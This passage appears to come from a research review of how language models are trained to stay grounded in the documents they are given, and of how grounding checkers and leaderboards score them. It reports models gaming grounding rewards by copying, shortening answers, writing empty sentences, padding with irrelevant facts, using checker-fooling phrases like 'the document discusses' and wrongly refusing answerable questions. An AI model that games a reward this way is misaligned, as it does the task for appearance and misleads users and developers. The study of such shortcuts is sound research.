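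The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. It gets one point for following this format and one if the short answer exactly matches the known answer. To score the long answer, Si and colleagues replace the passage with it and have the model answer the question again. The long answer gets a point if the new answer is correct. "Super Mario originated from Japan" passes this test, but the same sentence with an invented date added would also pass, because the test only shows that the long answer preserved one fact, not that the passage supports everything in it.

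Grounding nevertheless improved on long answers. MiniCheck, which was not used in training, checked simplified texts, answers to questions and summaries of news articles. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which it accepted every statement.

| Model | Summaries, before | Summaries, after | Simplified texts, before | Simplified texts, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
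| Llama-3-8B | 64.2 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 84.4 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 72.4 | 57.8 | 86.1 | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 75.7 | 82.3 | 91.1 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

CANOE's training included no summaries, yet it scored 74.4 on news summaries, compared with 70.3 for a method that trained the same Llama model on preference pairs for that task. GPT-4o's quality ratings also rose, which makes it less likely that the models passed MiniCheck by writing very little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions slightly lowered the two smaller models' MiniCheck scores on all three tasks, so the improvement came from the reinforcement learning.

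The point for the long answer was essential. When Si and colleagues trained Llama in the usual way, on short answers alone, it improved greatly at short questions but lost the ability to write long answers. Asked to summarize an article about the business of stand-up comedy, it replied "Comedy clubs." The average quality rating given by GPT-4o fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5 after. The team reported no MiniCheck score because copied fragments made it meaningless.

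CANOE is therefore good evidence that training on checkable answers can carry over to prose that no rule has checked. It doesn't show whether this holds for long documents, because the training passages and the news articles in the summary test are short. MiniCheck also misses errors, possibly including invented details that the reward doesn't catch.

### Putting a document back together

A document can also supply the correct answers itself, without anyone writing questions or marking evidence. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from a document and gave them to the model in shuffled order. The model had to say which paragraph belonged in which gap.

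The reward is the share of gaps filled correctly, but an answer that repeats or omits a paragraph earns 0. If the right order is B, A, D, C, then B, A, C, D earns 0.5. This partial credit avoids the problem of the four passages. A model that guesses the order of eight paragraphs gets them all right only once in 40,320 attempts, but on average it places one correctly and earns 0.125. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect answers, the Qwen model did much worse, though the Llama model did about as well.

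They trained on 14,000 books, papers and collections of code averaging 49,000 tokens, starting with two gaps and working up to eight. On four kinds of RULER task, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-1M rose from 68.9 to 72.2 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.8 to 67.1. With 30,000 documents, Qwen gained nearly ten points. Qwen did not improve when trained on the shortest documents instead of the longest.

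The gains on questions about documents were much smaller. *LongRLVR* used the same two starting models. If the two papers' scores are comparable, reconstruction raised Qwen from 65.0 to 68.3 on RULER-QA and from 33.0 to 33.8 on LongBench v2, while Llama fell from 62.8 to 61.2 on RULER-QA and stayed at 30.4 on LongBench v2. Most of Llama's improvement must then have come from the other RULER tasks, which involve tracking variables and finding frequent words. Putting paragraphs in order seems to teach a model to follow a long text, but there is little sign that it teaches the model to answer questions from one. The reconstruction study didn't test whether the model's prose was better supported.

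### What the rules leave unchecked

The tests in *LongRLVR* also score only a short answer or a choice among options, so they can't show whether the sentences around it are supported. A model could list clauses 3 and 41, give the correct rent of $12,600 and add that the tenant may end the lease early, which is in neither clause. It would still get the full reward of 2. To catch the added claim, a developer would still need a checker that compares each claim with the document. Gao and Marttinen also warn that the evidence their model records isn't guaranteed to be a faithful account of its reasoning.

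Summaries usually have no answer key. Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained on tasks that included summaries and other long answers, and used a 4-billion-parameter model to judge these. The judge accepted or rejected each answer after comparing it with a reference answer written by another model. It agreed with people on 84.8% of 250 examples. But an answer can resemble the reference without being supported by the source document. A judge that compares only the two texts may reject an answer for including something true that the reference omits, and it will miss an error that both contain.

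## How models raise the score without better grounding

A grounding score falls only when the checker rejects a claim, and a model can avoid rejections without getting better at reporting a document's contents. It can copy sentences from the document, write fewer sentences, write sentences too vague to be wrong, or decline to answer. Suppose an annual report attributes a fall in revenue to a lost contract and higher freight costs. One model copies the chairman's opening paragraph, another replies only that revenue fell, and a third replies that the report doesn't give the reasons. All three could score 1.0. A model that explains both causes in its own words but gets the size of the contract wrong would score lower.

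FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive answers, though its judges seem to miss most of them. A reward based only on the share of accepted claims does not exclude them at all. *Core* (2024), a paper on measuring how many of an answer's claims are true, gives the extreme example of a biography of Joe Biden that gets a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To prevent this, the paper counts only claims that are informative and not repeated.

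### Why copying pays

Copying is the hardest of these shortcuts to rule out, because a copied sentence usually is supported. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that summaries closer to the source's wording tend to be more faithful, so a new method can look better merely because it copies more. The recent methods it tested didn't consistently outperform simple systems that copied just as much.

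In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, from October 2026, Pham and colleagues worked out how much a grounding score pays for copying. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the source. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_o$ are the model's own. If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_o$ of the others, it accepts $n_c s_c + n_o s_o$ sentences in total. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho$ for the copied share $n_c/n$, gives the score:

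$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_o = s_o + \rho\,(s_c - s_o)$$

The score is the support rate of the model's own sentences, plus the copied share times the gap between that rate and the support rate of copied sentences. With rates of 0.80 for the model's own sentences and 0.95 for copied ones, a copied share of 0.4 gives a score of 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. Raising the copied share to 0.8 raises the score to 0.92 without making the model's own sentences any more reliable. To reach 0.92 with the copied share still at 0.4, the model would have to cut the unsupported share of its own sentences from 20% to 10%.

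The argument depends on whether the checker rejects a model's own sentences more often than copied ones, which the formula alone can't show. On ASQA, one of the question sets used for training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. The gap had the same direction for all four models and all four datasets sampled. In RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, 12.2% of the models' own sentences contained one, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences, so the gap isn't just a bias in the checker.

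This also affects methods other than reinforcement learning. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, the kept answers contained more copied text than the average answer, for every model and dataset. A developer who filters answers by grounding score, or uses it to build preference pairs, is therefore selecting for copying.

### What models learned from the reward

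Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to raise the score and tested the resulting models on ASQA. In the table, a sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The percentage is the share of empty sentences among the accepted sentences that the model wrote itself. Exact match measures how many of the reference answers appear in the model's answer.

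| Training | Score | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
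| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

With plain GRPO, the score rose to 98.9 while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of their content. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same reward. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers scored 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who monitored only copying would have thought the training had gone well.

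With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that no setting of the penalty would fix this. The ideal model under a KL penalty still makes every high-scoring answer more likely, whatever the reason for the high score, so a heavier penalty reduces both the shortcut and the improvement. But they tried only one nonzero weight, so the evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

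The copy penalty was a more direct fix. Pham and colleagues subtracted the copied share of the words, multiplied by the gap between $s_c$ and $s_o$, so that by the formula a copied sentence earned no more than one of the model's own. With this penalty, the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Its score of 92.0 was possible only if the checker accepted most of these refusals as supported. Across all the models and tests, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage said that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, but the model replied that the passages didn't contain the answer.

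DPO did less damage, perhaps because its answer pairs were fixed in advance, so training couldn't keep searching for higher-scoring answers. But copying still rose, even when the two answers in each pair had copied almost equally. Training the model to prefer the better-supported answer was enough to make its wording closer to the source's.

### Giving credit sentence by sentence

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated the effect on answers they had sampled before training. Among the sentences that GRPO would make more or less likely, it would raise the probability of 72% of the copied ones and 76% of the supported, informative ones that the model had written itself, so it barely distinguishes between the two kinds.

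Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise its credit depends on the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5} \quad \text{for } p > 0.5$$

A sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets a credit of 0.26, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.85. ASC then subtracts the average credit across all sentences in the group of answers and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole answers.

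Suppose a group has only two answers of three sentences each. Answer A has two supported sentences of the model's own and one copied sentence, so its grounding score is 1. Answer B has two supported sentences of the model's own and one unsupported sentence, so it scores 2/3. If every sentence that passes the tests earns the full credit of 1, the advantages are:

| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
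|---|---|---|
| A: each of the two supported sentences | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A: the copied sentence | 1.00 | −1.41 |
| B: each of the two supported sentences | −1.00 | 0.71 |
| B: the unsupported sentence | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and B's two good sentences less likely. ASC gets all six right, provided that the checker does.

The team trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were kept out of training. They also tried a plain sentence reward, which scores each sentence for support but ignores whether the sentence is copied or empty. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-31B judged the errors, and a smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported sentences. Neither of these two models was used in training.

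| Training | Errors in the model's own sentences | Supported sentences of its own, per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the model writes very little, so error rates alone aren't enough to rank these methods. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, ASC lowered the error rate by 38% at the median and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%.

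Whether ASC has the lowest error rate depends on which rivals are excluded for taking shortcuts. Pham and colleagues excluded any result where copying, emptiness or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or where the answers became much shorter. ASC then had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points instead of 3, it had the lowest in only 8. A comparison that doesn't depend on such a limit is more convincing. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no rival had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported sentences.

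Results from other checkers mostly supported the finding that ASC had improved the models' own sentences. With ASC, the smaller MiniCheck model accepted a larger share of these sentences in all 20 combinations, and AlignScore did in 19. The MiniCheck result is weaker evidence than it looks because the checker that supplied the reward was a larger MiniCheck model, and the two may make similar mistakes.

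The human check doesn't have this problem. For each of 250 questions, annotators labelled one sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with the 38% reduction Gemma had measured for the same model and question set. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers, preferring ASC's in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties.

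Models trained with ASC seldom refuse to answer, even when the passages don't contain the answer, because a refusal usually earns no credit. On questions where the untrained model had rightly declined, Gemma usually preferred the refusal to the ASC model's attempt. The copy test looks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models made little use of this in these runs, and they produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations.

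All of these experiments used one to five short passages per question. The incentive to copy could well be stronger with long documents, though Pham and colleagues didn't test this. A retriever easily finds the source of a copied sentence, but checkers often reject correct claims that combine distant passages, as with the two clauses of the lease. If these errors lowered the acceptance rate for a model's own sentences from 0.80 to 0.60, raising the copied share from 0.4 to 0.8 would add 0.14 to the score instead of 0.06.

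### Graded scores and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers who train models to be truthful have run into similar problems. Their checkers compare each claim with retrieved web pages instead of a document in the prompt, so the results apply to grounding only by analogy.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a checker called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence for each. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail.

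They compared several rewards. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of supported claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of supported claims, and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

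Rewarding detail made the answers more accurate and more detailed, as measured by VeriScore, but GPT-4o preferred them least. The model had padded them with general facts that had little to do with the question. The relevance reward, which a language model gave when it preferred the new answer to the original model's, fixed this but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

The researchers had warned that a reward for accuracy alone would encourage short answers. Here the reward lowered the total number of claims per answer only slightly, from about 46 to 40, while the number of supported claims rose. The formula may have limited the shortening because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number plus one. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

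Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, blame the graded score. They trained Qwen3-8B separately with VeriScore and with a binary reward, which is 0 if a judge finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages and 1 otherwise. Both cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers, from 61.9% to 40.6% with VeriScore and 37.5% with the binary reward. But on AlpacaEval, where a language model rates the general quality of answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore and only to 53.9 with the binary reward. The VeriScore model learned to write vaguer answers and add true but irrelevant statements.

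The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical argument that the binary reward makes faulty answers less likely without changing the relative probabilities of the faultless ones. This follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the ideal model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β). If all faultless answers earn 1, they get the same multiplier. Under a graded reward, a bland answer that scores 1.0 gets a larger multiplier than a detailed one that scores 0.95.

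That argument doesn't imply that answers will stay as long, however, because short answers are more often faultless. In the earlier example, 59% of five-claim answers and 12% of twenty-claim answers passed. If a model writes both equally often, 83% of its faultless answers are short. As training removes the faulty answers, the average answer gets shorter, even though the relative probabilities of the faultless answers haven't changed.

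The experiments fit this. On biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model dropped were mostly wrong. But in a test of different KL penalty weights, 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented them. The penalty evidently does help against some shortcuts, even if it didn't help much in Pham and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward with no KL penalty, and their models' answers ended up with about half as many claims.

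A binary score isn't enough by itself, either. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still fell. Their own reward penalizes only contradictions, so it differs from a grounding check. If an answer attributes a fall in revenue to a strike that the annual report never mentions, nothing in the report contradicts the claim, and the answer keeps its full reward. A developer who wanted grounded answers would have to make the judge reject unsupported claims too.

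### Phrases that raise a checker's score

Besides exploiting what a grounding score leaves out, a model could exploit mistakes in the checker itself. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for phrases that checkers reward for no good reason. They searched each checker's highest-scoring summaries for unusually common word pairs. One result was the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

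On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, either phrase submitted in place of a summary scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. In another, MiniCheck's rating of a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5.

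Ramprasad and Wallace also found that copying from the source raised scores. When they added a random source sentence to an inaccurate summary, most of the checkers raised its score at least as much as they did for a real correction. As in Mujahid and colleagues' tests, some increase is reasonable, but the added sentence doesn't fix the original error.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompted judge, was much harder to fool with added phrases, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the article. The researchers gave it altered Wikipedia articles that each contained a false fact, along with one summary that repeated the false fact and another that gave the true one. The first summary should score higher because the altered article supports it. The judge scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. When the articles were accurate, it made similar mistakes in 0.2%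 of cases.

Nobody trained a model on these scores, so the study doesn't show that a model would discover such phrases. But reinforcement learning samples many answers and reinforces those that score well, so a stock phrase that adds 0.1 to nearly every answer's score would be easy to learn. A developer who uses a small checker as a reward could look for this by listing the phrases that become more common during training.

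### The case for copying

Copying is sometimes appropriate. A lawyer who asks about a termination clause probably wants its exact words, and a paraphrase would only add a risk of error. Pham and colleagues accept this, and note that a model trained with an ordinary grounding reward already gives verbatim text to anyone who wants it.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems, from one that returned only excerpts to ones that rewrote the material freely, and had people rate the answers and check the citations. Rewriting raised the perceived usefulness of answers by as much as 200%, but it lowered the share of properly cited sentences by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. In a separate survey of 200 people, respondents preferred search engines to language models without citations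 for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. Quotation is therefore more useful than rewriting when a mistake would have serious consequences, but rewriting is better when the reader wants a quick explanation.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further by training models to copy more. They had noticed that, among the six models whose answers appear in RAGTruth, those that copied more hallucinated less. Six models are too few to prove much, but the pattern agrees with the human labels that Pham and colleagues counted. Long and colleagues then had models write answers that reused the source's sentences, and built preference pairs that ranked these answers above ordinary ones.

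FaithEval tests models on texts that contradict what they have learned. After this training, which used only 365 questions and their source texts, Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of FaithEval's questions according to the text. The best competing method, trained on 18,000 examples, reached 80.2%, and Si and colleagues' CANOE reached 71.4%. Average accuracy on ordinary texts also rose across three models, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

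It isn't clear how much of this came from copying. Where the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses, so training on the pairs also directly taught the model to choose the answer that matches the text. The tests score the final answer and don't show whether the surrounding sentences are useful or well grounded.

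Heavy copying can also make answers hard to read. Long and colleagues treat high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts a text poorly, as a sign of poor fluency. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, answers made entirely of rearranged source sentences had a perplexity of 47, compared with 19 to 27 for ordinary answers. A less strict method, in which the model revised its draft until it contained enough source text, lowered the perplexity to 21. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat a source's errors and biases word for word.

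These results don't justify the copying that Pham and colleagues observed. Under plain GRPO, exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the model was copying sentences that were safe to copy and often leaving out the answer. Copying also can't supply an answer that the document never states. If a tenant asks for the wording of clause 41, the best reply is the clause in quotation marks, which a simple text search can verify. If the tenant asks for the rent in year two, the model has to work out the answer, $12,600, because no sentence in the lease contains it.

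## Reports from developers and public leaderboards

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of a small model's training and measured the difference. Companies that release models change dozens of things at once and usually publish only the final scores. Their reports are good evidence that a method is used at scale, but weak evidence of its effect. Public leaderboards list scores for many released models on the same documents, but those scores don't show why one model does better than another.

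### Beam's two training environments

Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to score the answers) for training a model to stay faithful to the documents in its prompt. Both focus on contexts longer than 32,000 tokens.

In the first environment, a language model takes a Wikipedia article or web page and writes a request about it that needs a long answer, such as a summary or a list of pros and cons. For longer inputs, the developers pack 2 to 40 documents on the same topic into one context. Half of the requests about these contexts require comparing or combining information scattered over several documents. The other half require a chain of four to seven steps, such as looking up dates, subtracting them and ranking the results. Using documents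 on one topic probably makes the test harder than adding unrelated filler would.

Two judges score each answer, with instructions adapted from FACTS Grounding. One checks that the answer addresses every part of the request, using a reference answer as a guide, and the other checks that the context supports every claim. The first judge should catch replies like the one about "challenges in Q3" if it is stricter than the equivalent stage in FACTS Grounding. The description of the environment gives no error rates for either judge.

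The developers built the second environment because they found that judges become less reliable as the context grows. It starts from a database, so the answers are known in advance. In a database of leases, for example, one query finds the city with the highest average rent, and a second finds the longest lease in that city. The database returns the answer and the facts it depends on. The developers write those facts into documents, add distracting material and have the model answer from the text. A program then checks the model's answer.

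Each kind of database operation corresponds to a reading skill. Selecting rows corresponds to retrieval, and averaging or ranking them to reasoning. A query that uses an earlier query's result, like the second query about the leases, requires the model to find one fact before it can look for the next. The database identifies the relevant facts exactly, whereas LongRLVR uses reference passages chosen by a model, but the program still checks only the final answer.

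Reflection also used grounding checks as filters before reinforcement learning. For tasks with inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, a model wrote several answers, and a judge scored the open-ended ones for correctness, grounding and completeness. The developers kept the best answer to each task if it scored high enough. They write that these examples produced significant gains on long-context benchmarks, but they give no figures.

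### What Beam's scores show

Beam scored 67.5% on LongBench v2, compared with 50.1% for human experts and 66.3% for Qwen 3.8 Max, a model nearly five times as large. The test has about 500 questions, so Beam's lead of about one point over Qwen could easily be due to chance. Because the test is multiple-choice, it also doesn't measure whether Beam's written answers stay within their sources, and none of the general-capability results in the report measures that directly.

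The developers don't appear to have published a comparison of training with and without the two environments. The nearest substitute is a comparison of the two intermediate models they merged to make Beam. One specialized in coding, reasoning and other agent work. The other, the "alignment teacher", trained in the grounding environments. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents, the first scored 66.3% and the alignment teacher 78.0%. Both began from the same checkpoint, but the alignment teacher also learned from different examples and from rewards for following instructions, so the gap can't all be attributed to the grounding environments.

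Beam learned by matching its two teachers' probabilities for each next token, and never received a grounding reward itself. Each teacher supervised about half of Beam's answers on grounding and long-document tasks. Beam scored 66.8% on LongBench v2, compared with 63.1% for the alignment teacher under the same settings. Something besides the two environments therefore probably contributed to Beam's score, perhaps the other teacher's stronger reasoning.

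The report gives more detail on exploited rewards, though its examples come from other parts of the training. One judge graded factual answers that the model gave from memory, using five levels that depended partly on how confident the answer sounded. The model learned to exploit how the judge interpreted its wording, so the developers reduced the levels to three: correct, declined and wrong. In an early version of the conversation training, quality rose and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model.

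The developers also found a way to predict which behaviours a reward will encourage. Let $q$ be the share of answers that show some behaviour, $L$ the log-odds of that share, and $g$ the number of standard deviations by which those answers outscore the others. During training with GRPO, the behaviour spreads at roughly the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q)$$

where $c$ is a constant that the developers fitted on a single run. They can measure $q$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen groups of scored answers. A related equation predicted how much each reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

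A developer could apply the same measurement to a grounding reward by checking beforehand whether answers that copy, refuse or say very little score above the rest. Short trial runs may also be misleading. Under the equation, for the same $g$, the log-odds of a shortcut found in 1% of answers initially rise about 25 times more slowly than those of a shortcut found in half of them. A trial might end before the shortcut became common enough to notice.

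### Thomson Reuters' legal models

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, has used claim checks to build preference pairs and to provide a reward. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted two open-weight Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company's research system plans a search, retrieves documents, condenses them and writes a report with citations.

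To build pairs for the condensing and writing steps, the team had several models continue from the same point in a research task. A judge split each result into claims and scored how well the available sources supported them. The team paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest and discarded pairs that differed by less than 0.10. In one pair, the source was an English practice note about lay people who help litigants in court. The rejected summary said courts may let these helpers address the court "in exceptional circumstances", a condition that isn't in the note. It scored 0.71, and the preferred summary scored 0.94.

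Most pairs were closer than that, with a median difference of 0.14, so random variation in the judge's scores could matter. Chen and colleagues measured such variation for their reinforcement learning rewards by having a judge score the same answer several times. They then compared it with the spread of scores across different answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\text{variance across answers}}{\text{variance across repeated scores of one answer}} - 1$$

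If the variance is 0.02 across answers and 0.01 across repeated scores, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1, so real differences and noise are equally large. The team rejected versions of a reward in which noise dominated, and found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise in training. However, the ratio measures only consistency, and a judge that accepts the same false claim every time adds no noise. The team therefore also used experts' judgments to decide whether a reward measured the right thing.

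During reinforcement learning, the factuality reward is the average of these points over all claims in an answer:

| Verdict on a claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Supported by a cited document | 1 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No citation, or no support found | 0.1 |
| Cited document is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicted by the cited document | 0 |

A second check can accept a claim that has no direct support but follows from other claims the judge has accepted. If an answer about the lease states the base rent from clause 3 and the 5% increase from clause 41, the judge could then accept $12,600 because it follows from them. The check doesn't help if the answer gives only the final figure, and it doesn't catch the wrong answer of $12,000, which clause 3 seems to support directly.

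While the smaller model trained, the share of claims that the judge found directly supported rose from 47% to 65%. Claims with an irrelevant citation fell from about 19% to 14%, and contradicted claims hardly changed overall, though they reached 9% partway through. Claims without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%, so up to two-thirds of the gain may come from claims that the model had previously left uncited. Chen and colleagues call adding citations an easily learned solution. The scoring encourages it, because an irrelevant citation lowers the score by only 0.05 and a supporting one raises it by 0.9. Leaving aside partial support and contradictions, adding a citation raises the expected score whenever the judge has more than about a 5% chance of accepting it.

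All of these percentages come from the same judge that supplied the reward. The broader test results are mixed. On a group of general factuality tests, the smaller model scored 61.1, up from 58.8 for the Qwen model it started from, but the larger one fell from 76.2 to 73.7. On questions written by professionals, the larger model rose from 86.7 to 89.2, but only one of the five parts of that test measures whether claims match the attached documents. As with Beam, the final scores reflect many changes besides the claim checks.

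### FACTS Grounding scores

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually disclose less about their rewards than these two companies, so outsiders depend more on test scores to judge their models. Cheng and colleagues published the models' scores on version 2 of FACTS Grounding in December 2025. Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the test and keeps some of the prompts private.

| Model | Answers judged fully grounded |
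|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. That is only two points above December's best score, a gap about the size of the margin of error, and it is weak evidence about the models released since.

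Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5. The all-or-nothing rule may exaggerate these gaps. If every answer contained 20 claims with independent errors, o3's score would mean that about 95% of its claims were supported, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would mean 98.5%.

The choice of judges affects the scores too. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists developers' own results on version 1, under the older judges. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3%. Their scores under the new judges are about 14 and 15 points lower, respectively. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro may differ slightly from the version scored by the new judges, but the similar drop for both models suggests that the new judges are stricter.

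These stricter judges also reject some good answers. At the error rates from their validation test, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, so the leading models may be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear. But the same rates imply that a model with no fully grounded answers would score about 42%, and o3 and o4-mini scored below that, so the rates can't apply equally to every model.

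The two judges came second and third in the test they judged. The slight favouritism measured in version 1 could explain a little of this, but not much of the 33-point gap between GPT-5 and o3, which are both from OpenAI.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has run a public test of summaries since 2023. In late 2025, it replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Models must summarize each article using only what it contains, without drawing inferences. The company's checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

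Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Other models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, also exceeded 10%.

Reasoning models may really add more unsupported material. They may also combine facts from different parts of an article, which the instructions forbid. Small checkers often reject such combinations even when the conclusion is sound. Vectara, which sells the checker, gives no error rates for it on the new articles, so readers can't tell these explanations apart from the results.

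Rates were also generally higher for longer articles. This fits the evidence that models and checkers both do worse on long documents, but the test's limit on summary length may contribute. A summary can be up to 20% as long as its article, so longer articles allow longer summaries, with more claims that could fail. The rates exclude refusals, which the leaderboard reports separately.

### Where the two rankings disagree

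Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the top of FACTS Grounding but outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-5 was also among the leaders on FACTS Grounding, but Vectara's checker rejected more than one in ten of its summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first on Vectara's leaderboard but scored 84.1% on version 1 of FACTS Grounding, slightly below Flash and Pro, according to the developers' figures.

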